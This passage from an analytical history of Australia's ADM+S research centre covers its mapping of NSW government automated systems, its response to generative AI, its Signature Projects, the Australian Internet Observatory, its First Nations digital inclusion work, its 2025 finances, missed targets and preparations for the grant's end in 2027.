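That makes 213 systems. The Ombudsman's office then followed up with agencies, and the list it gave to the state parliament on 8 March 2024 had 275, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). The centre's annual report described these as more than 270 systems "in use in NSW", but the NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) also covers systems in development, and about a third of those in the state survey were still plans, pilots or works in progress.

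The true number could be much higher, because two-thirds of the bodies the team contacted did not respond. The search of public material found another 702 possible tools, according to Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024). Official descriptions were often too vague for the researchers to be sure about them. No rural council named a system in the survey, but the search found at least one possible system in every category of council. Weatherall and colleagues called their work "a mapping, not a counting", partly because it is often unclear where one system ends and the next begins.

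Many of the systems the team found were simple. The most common technology in state government was structured decision-making, in which software takes an official through a set of questions or rules. It featured in 45 of the 99 systems the team could classify by technology. Full automation was rare. Transport for NSW, for example, used cameras to detect driving offences, but officers reviewed the evidence before issuing a penalty. The stakes varied widely. One council had an online tool that told residents whether they needed a permit to prune a tree, while the prison service used a partly automated decision tree to help classify inmates and planned to add predictive analytics.

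Birth registration was one of the exceptions. It could run without any human involvement, and parents liked the convenience. But a journalist found that the legal ban on obscene or offensive names was harder to automate than the other rules.

The team judged these systems by four requirements adapted from the Ombudsman's earlier report: proper legal authority, fair procedures, a sound assessment of the relevant facts, and adequate records. These are much easier to check than the centre's definitions of responsible, ethical and inclusive, which the team did not use. In 26 more detailed survey responses, agencies commonly reported testing for accuracy, but fewer than half of the systems had received legal input at the design stage, and few had been tested for accessibility to people with disabilities. The project established that automation was widespread in NSW, but the researchers did not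 audit individual systems or establish how well they worked. They also could not tell how much a system's advice influenced the official who received it.

### The arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when the centre was just over two years into its grant. In February 2023 Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, requested a rapid report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, and two of the centre's leaders, Thomas and Burgess, led it with Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University and Shazia Sadiq of the University of Queensland, according to Dela Cruz's *Generative AI* (2023).

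Thomas and Burgess called 2023 "the year of the chatbot" in that year's annual report. They wrote that the new tools had caused anxiety and excitement in schools, media companies and laboratories, and had raised new questions about the future of web search. For researchers, generative AI offered new methods but was harder to observe. Shiff wrote that ChatGPT had shown the digital economy's "continuing capacity to surprise".

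The directors thought the rapid adoption of ChatGPT "underlined the importance" of studying technology in its social setting, as the centre already did, and they did not treat it as a reason to change course. Their view has some merit, since the questions about data, machines, institutions and people apply to a chatbot as well as to a welfare system. The term "decision-making" fits chatbots less well. A chatbot that drafts a letter makes no decision in the usual sense, although one that summarises public submissions for an official, as an NSW agency was already trialling, may well influence the official's decision.

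However, they saw a need to take stock before the second half of the grant because so much had changed since they devised the centre in 2018 and 2019. The search team already planned to use generative AI to write many versions of the same query, which would address the main weakness of its first study. The Ad Observatory planned to examine how advertisers used the technology to create and target ads.

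## Mid-term review, generative AI and the approach of the grant's end, 2024 to 2026

ADM+S said in its 2023 annual report that it planned to complete its mid-term review by the ARC in 2024 and act on the recommendations. Neither the review nor the centre's response appears to be public. In its 2025 annual report, ADM+S wrote only that it would "continue to implement the agreed actions" in 2026, "with a strong focus on international impact and engagement". It is unclear whether the reviewers asked for more international work or the centre chose that emphasis.

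The mid-term review of ADM+S was presumably similar to that of CDM, the dark matter centre that won funding in the same round. According to a CDM schedule, the centre prepared a written submission, and a panel then interviewed its members. The panel set aside two to three hours to discuss the centre's performance in private, with only ARC staff present. CDM held mock interviews beforehand, with practice questions for students, postdoctoral researchers and the centre's leaders.

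The evidence that ADM+S has since become more international is mixed. Its members made 71 visits to overseas laboratories and research institutions in 2025, up from 35 in 2023, but the number of international visitors fell from 30 to 27. The centre's 2023 and 2025 maps of its partners and collaborators have the same figures for every continent, from 93 organisations in Australia to one in South America, so the centre probably reused the old map.

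### The nine Signature Projects

On 1 July 2024 the centre announced its projects for the second half of its term. In ADM+S Centre's *The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2024), Thomas said it was moving from "discovery and investigation" to larger projects that combined the humanities and social sciences with computing. He wanted them to help decide how Australia should respond to new technologies. A year later, in ADM+S Centre's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025), he attributed the change more specifically to the arrival of popular generative AI applications and the debates they had started about education, work and creative practice.

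The mid-term review probably did not prompt the change. By the end of 2023 the centre was already finalising a four-year budget for its second phase and expected new students to start in mid-2024. It wanted fewer projects that involved the whole centre. The 2023 annual report listed 48 projects, while the 2025 report lists 12 under "signature research".

The centre counts nine of these as new, although the July 2024 announcement listed 11. The other two must be the Australian Digital Inclusion Index and Mapping the Digital Gap, which already existed. Two of the nine, on advertising and search, continue the centre's best-known early studies.

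| Signature Project | Subject |
|---|---|
| ADM, Ecosystems and Multispecies Relationships | The effects of automation on animals and the environment |
| Australian Ad Observatory | Targeted advertising on mobile phones |
| Australian Search Experience 2.0 | Search results, including how they vary with the wording of a query |
| Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI | What people and institutions need in order to use AI well |
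| Evaluating Automated Cultural Curating and Ranking Systems with Synthetic Data | How software selects and ranks cultural works |
| GenAISim | Simulations in which AI agents stand in for groups with different interests |
| Generative Authenticity | What authenticity means when AI can generate content |
| Language and Cultural Diversity in ADM | Automation and cultural difference in the Asia-Pacific region |
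| The Regulatory Project | The regulation of automated systems |

The ecosystems project departs furthest from the 2019 plan, whose four sectors did not include the environment. Mardi Reardon-Smith, an anthropologist on the team, has done fieldwork on the use of AI to control feral cats. Other members have run focus groups on what the public knows about the environmental effects of data centres. The team also plans a guide to environmental data for governments, companies and communities. The guide will consider whether automated systems should undergo environmental impact assessments. ADM+S connects this work to health and chose "Automated Human and Planetary Health" as the theme of its 2026 symposium.

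The new Ad Observatory can record the ads people see on their phones, which the old one could not. Volunteers install an app that runs in the background and captures the ads they see on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Hundreds of people have taken part, though they are not a representative sample. Before the federal election of May 2025, the app picked up political ads from third parties that presented themselves as grassroots campaigns.

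Some of the centre's recent work involves building systems as well as studying them. In 2025 its researchers won two international competitions for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. In 2026 ADM+S planned to expand its partnership with the ABC to develop a "public service news algorithm" for ABC News. This project comes closer than most of the early research to the centre's stated mission of helping to "develop" responsible systems, and a working algorithm would let the centre test its own principles.

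### An old mission in new language

ADM+S's mission, four objectives and definitions of "responsible", "ethical" and "inclusive" are practically the same in its 2025 annual report as in its 2023 one, and neither they nor the centre's vision mentions AI. The vision, "creating knowledge and strategies" for ADM with those three qualities, closely follows the purpose for which the government funded the centre.

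In 2023 the centre described its structure as able to adapt to "the rapid expansion of automated decision-making", and by 2025 it had added "and AI". Deena Shiff, who chairs the advisory board, wrote in the 2025 report that the government had set up the centre to support "ethical, responsible and inclusive AI and automation". Her description gives AI more prominence than the original purpose did, which mentioned machine learning but was mainly about automated decisions. Putting AI first also makes it easier to overlook simple rule-based systems, the most common kind that the centre's researchers found in the New South Wales state government.

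The name of the transport sector, now "mobilities", has varied more. The ADM+S Centre's *Annual Reports*, a page of yearly summaries, lists it as "transport and mobility" for 2021 and "transport" for 2022.

The centre has a newer theme, "AI capabilities", its term for the social and institutional abilities needed to use AI responsibly, as distinct from what the technology can do. ADM+S Centre's *ADM+S 2025 Annual Report highlights growing impact of AI and ADM research* (2026) describes work on these abilities with telecommunications companies, libraries, humanitarian organisations and health advocates. The centre has also begun to map who uses generative AI in Australia. Early findings suggest that adoption is widespread but mostly follows existing social and economic inequalities, and may deepen some of them.

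In October 2026 the centre published the results of a community panel on AI, with 25 participants aged 19 to 68. *Knowing when and when not to use AI* (Nickels, 2026) reports that the participants found AI increasingly hard to avoid. They thought it more important to be able to question AI and decide when to use it than to know how it works. The panel was too small to represent Australians generally, but its view supports the centre's choice to study judgement and social support alongside technical skill.

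### The $14.4 million and the Australian Internet Observatory

The centre reported $14.4 million in "new investment" for 2024, which was not an increase in its ARC grant. The total included federal funding for a national study of Indigenous digital inclusion and support for a new research facility, the Australian Internet Observatory, but the centre's announcement does not give the amount for either.

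ADM+S counts outside income broadly. Its 2023 figure of $4.7 million covered new grants that its researchers had won for work related to ADM, including $2.6 million from the ARC's Discovery program. Such grants pay for particular projects, and the centre leaves them out of its official accounts unless they come from its member universities or partners. Its staff secured $30.6 million in additional research income between 2020 and the end of 2025. If the centre counted the $14.4 million in the same way, nearly half of the $30.6 million came in a single year.

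The Australian Internet Observatory turns methods from the centre's own projects into a service for other researchers. Amanda Lawrence of RMIT directs it. Five of the centre's universities are partners, along with Deakin University, which is not a node of the centre. The Australian Research Data Commons, a national body that supports research data, co-invests in the observatory and gets its own funding from the federal research infrastructure program.

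Researchers can collect data through the Observatory in three main ways:

- a browser plugin, which records what a person sees on a computer;
- a phone app like the one the Ad Observatory uses;
- a data download, in which a person asks a platform for a copy of their own records and passes it on.

A separate project on Australians' experience of TikTok has used the download method. A researcher might use such records to see which videos the app showed a teenager over several months, without asking TikTok for access to its systems. This independence matters because a platform can close off official access to its data at any time. Collecting data from participants also creates a serious privacy problem, since a phone screen or personal archive may include information about friends who never agreed to take part. The Observatory is building secure storage and rules for ethical access, including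 principles for Indigenous control of data.

The centre expects the Observatory to be "a lasting legacy" of its work. The Observatory has a better chance than most projects of outliving the ARC grant, because it has its own funding and users outside the centre. It will still need money for maintenance, since any change to Facebook or TikTok could break the tools that rely on them.

### First Nations digital inclusion

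Digital inclusion concerns whether people can get online, afford to stay online and use what they find there. The centre's Mapping the Digital Gap project studies digital inclusion, local media and information services in remote First Nations communities. The centre runs the project with First Nations organisations and Telstra, a formal partner of the centre, which pays for it. The first phase covered 12 communities and produced its final report in December 2025. Telstra agreed to support a second phase, in new places, from 2025 to 2028.

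In May 2024 the centre launched a companion project, Measuring Digital Inclusion for First Nations Australians, which extends the research to cities and regional towns. Together, the two projects should produce the first comprehensive national study of First Nations digital inclusion. Governments need this data to judge progress towards the digital inclusion target in Closing the Gap, the national agreement to reduce Indigenous disadvantage.

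Much of this research is about internet access and would make sense even if no decisions were automated. It is relevant to automated decision-making because people increasingly encounter automated systems online. Someone in a remote community who shares one phone with several relatives may miss an automatic welfare notice, even if the rule behind it is fair. ADM+S similarly argues that faster automation makes access to essential online services more important.

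The centre says Mapping the Digital Gap helped make the case for "significant new public and commercial investment" in remote communities, but it does not say how much of that investment would have happened anyway. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has adopted the Australian Digital Inclusion Index as a key indicator of digital preparedness and economic resilience, which is firmer evidence of influence.

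Telstra's role calls for some caution because the company sells services in the communities under study and has an interest in how researchers describe the gaps. The centre has also struggled to recruit Indigenous researchers at the start of their careers. It aimed to make three Indigenous pre-doctoral appointments in each of 2023 and 2025 but made none. It did recruit more senior First Nations staff in 2025, including a principal research fellow and a project manager for the two studies.

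### One university fewer

The centre had nine Australian universities in 2023 and eight in 2025. Western Sydney University is missing from the current list, so it must have stopped being a node in 2024 or 2025, but the centre has not publicly explained why. The change also appears on UNSW's website, where an older page, *Automated Decision Making and Society*, refers to nine universities and a newer one, *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, refers to eight.

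The reason may be that Heather Horst, who led the Western Sydney node, changed jobs. The 2025 report still lists her on the Executive Committee. Yasmin Tambiah, a member of the centre's professional staff, is listed under Western Sydney in 2023 and under the University of Sydney in 2025. If Horst made the same move, the node would have lost its leader. This is only a guess, and several other Western Sydney researchers, including Gerard Goggin and Liam Magee, remain associate investigators of the centre.

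The number of partner organisations fell from 21 to 20 over the same period, close to the original 22, so the 33 that Thomas and Burgess counted in late 2021 probably included some looser collaborators. The University of Bristol is a new partner. Volvo, a founding partner, is now listed only as a "key collaborating organisation", again without explanation.

Google Australia and Telstra are now the only companies among the 20 organisations on the list. The rest are mostly universities, research institutes, public bodies and advocacy groups, such as the Australian Council of Social Service and the Consumer Policy Research Centre. This mix suits the centre's research on how technology affects the public better than it suits the centre's objective of changing how companies build their products.

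### The 2025 accounts

| 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| ARC grant | $5.48 million |
| Cash from universities | $1.16 million |
| Cash from partners | $0.64 million |
| Total income | $7.28 million |
| Total spending | $7.74 million |
| Carried forward to 2026 | $9.89 million |

Staff took up 72 per cent of spending. The centre also received about $5.2 million in kind, mostly the time of university staff. Its partners gave almost as much in cash as in kind, whereas partners across the whole funding round had pledged less than 8 per cent of their contributions in cash. Telstra probably accounts for much of the difference.

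The centre had a reserve of $9.89 million, although it spent $462,000 more than it received that year. Part of the reserve exists because the centre started late. At the end of 2023 it still held almost $2.9 million from 2020, which it was keeping for 2027, and some of Telstra's money for Mapping the Digital Gap.

The reserve should last until the grant ends. At the 2025 rate of spending, the 20 months from January 2026 to August 2027 would cost about $12.9 million. With the same income in 2026 as in 2025 and none in 2027, the centre would have about $17.2 million to spend. It therefore seems to have some room for closing costs or a short extension, although it may already have committed part of the money.

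### Missed targets

ADM+S met or beat most of its targets for 2025, some by very wide margins. For instance, it aimed to have 20 undergraduates in related courses and had 1,320. It had also planned to revise the targets for its second phase. The target for conference publications was 75 in 2023, when the centre produced 43, and 50 in 2025, when it produced 51.

Postgraduate completions reached 56, well short of the target of 100. The centre considers itself on track for 150 by its close because it has another 108 doctoral students. This seems optimistic, since it would need 94 more completions in about 20 months and 22 of those students started only in 2025. If the other 86 all finished and none of the 22 did, the total would be 142. Master's students could add a few more, but some doctoral students will probably take longer than planned or leave.

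The centre also missed its target for cross-node publications, which have authors from more than one of its universities. It produced 63, down from 93 the year before, against a target of 110. ADM+S still presents the result as a sign of closer collaboration, because the share of such publications rose from 18 per cent (93 of 518) to 50 per cent (63 of 125).

The comparison is unsound because the 2025 figure of 125 counts only journal articles. The centre produced 211 publications that year, counting books, book chapters and conference papers as well, and 30 per cent of them were cross-node. The 2024 base of 518 is so large that it probably included presentations or other kinds of output. A fairer comparison is with 2023, when 53 of 193 publications, or 27 per cent, were cross-node. The cross-node share has therefore grown slightly since 2023, but the number of cross-node publications fell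 by about a third between 2024 and 2025.

This matters more for ADM+S than it might for another research group, because bringing universities and disciplines together is a main reason to fund a centre. Counting cross-node papers is an imperfect measure of that because it ignores discipline. The count would include a paper by two lawyers at different universities but leave out one by a lawyer and a computer scientist at the same university.

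### Preparing for August 2027

The grant register gives an end date of 26 August 2027, which fits most of the other evidence. UNSW describes the centre as funded until 2027, and ADM+S labels its current projects "2024-2027". A University of Queensland page gives 2028, but no known change to the grant supports this. The later date may be a mistake or reflect work, such as Mapping the Digital Gap, that will continue under other funding.

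Thomas was still director in the 2025 annual report, published in April 2026, and the centre does not appear to have announced a successor since. He handed over the chair of its equity and diversity committee to Jean Burgess. In November 2025 the centre promoted three associate investigators, Kath Albury, James Meese and Michael Richardson, to chief investigator as part of what it called succession planning. With less than two years of the grant left, these promotions may help the researchers' later careers and funding bids more than the running of the centre.

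The centre's 2026 plan prioritises "legacy planning", so that others continue to use its research after the grant ends. The plan includes support for the Australian Internet Observatory, open access to publications and more work with the advisory board on how to use each project's results. It does not mention a bid for a second centre.

Any such bid would probably have to compete with others. According to the Australian Research Council (2024), the minister also decides how much each winning centre receives and for how long. It is unclear whether the rules allow the ARC to renew an existing centre without a new competition. In its selection report for centres starting in 2026, the ARC gives 20 per cent of the assessment to research environment, mentoring and culture, where an established centre could point to its record. ADM+S has not publicly identified any centre from that round as its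 successor, and it is unclear whether any will take up part of its work.
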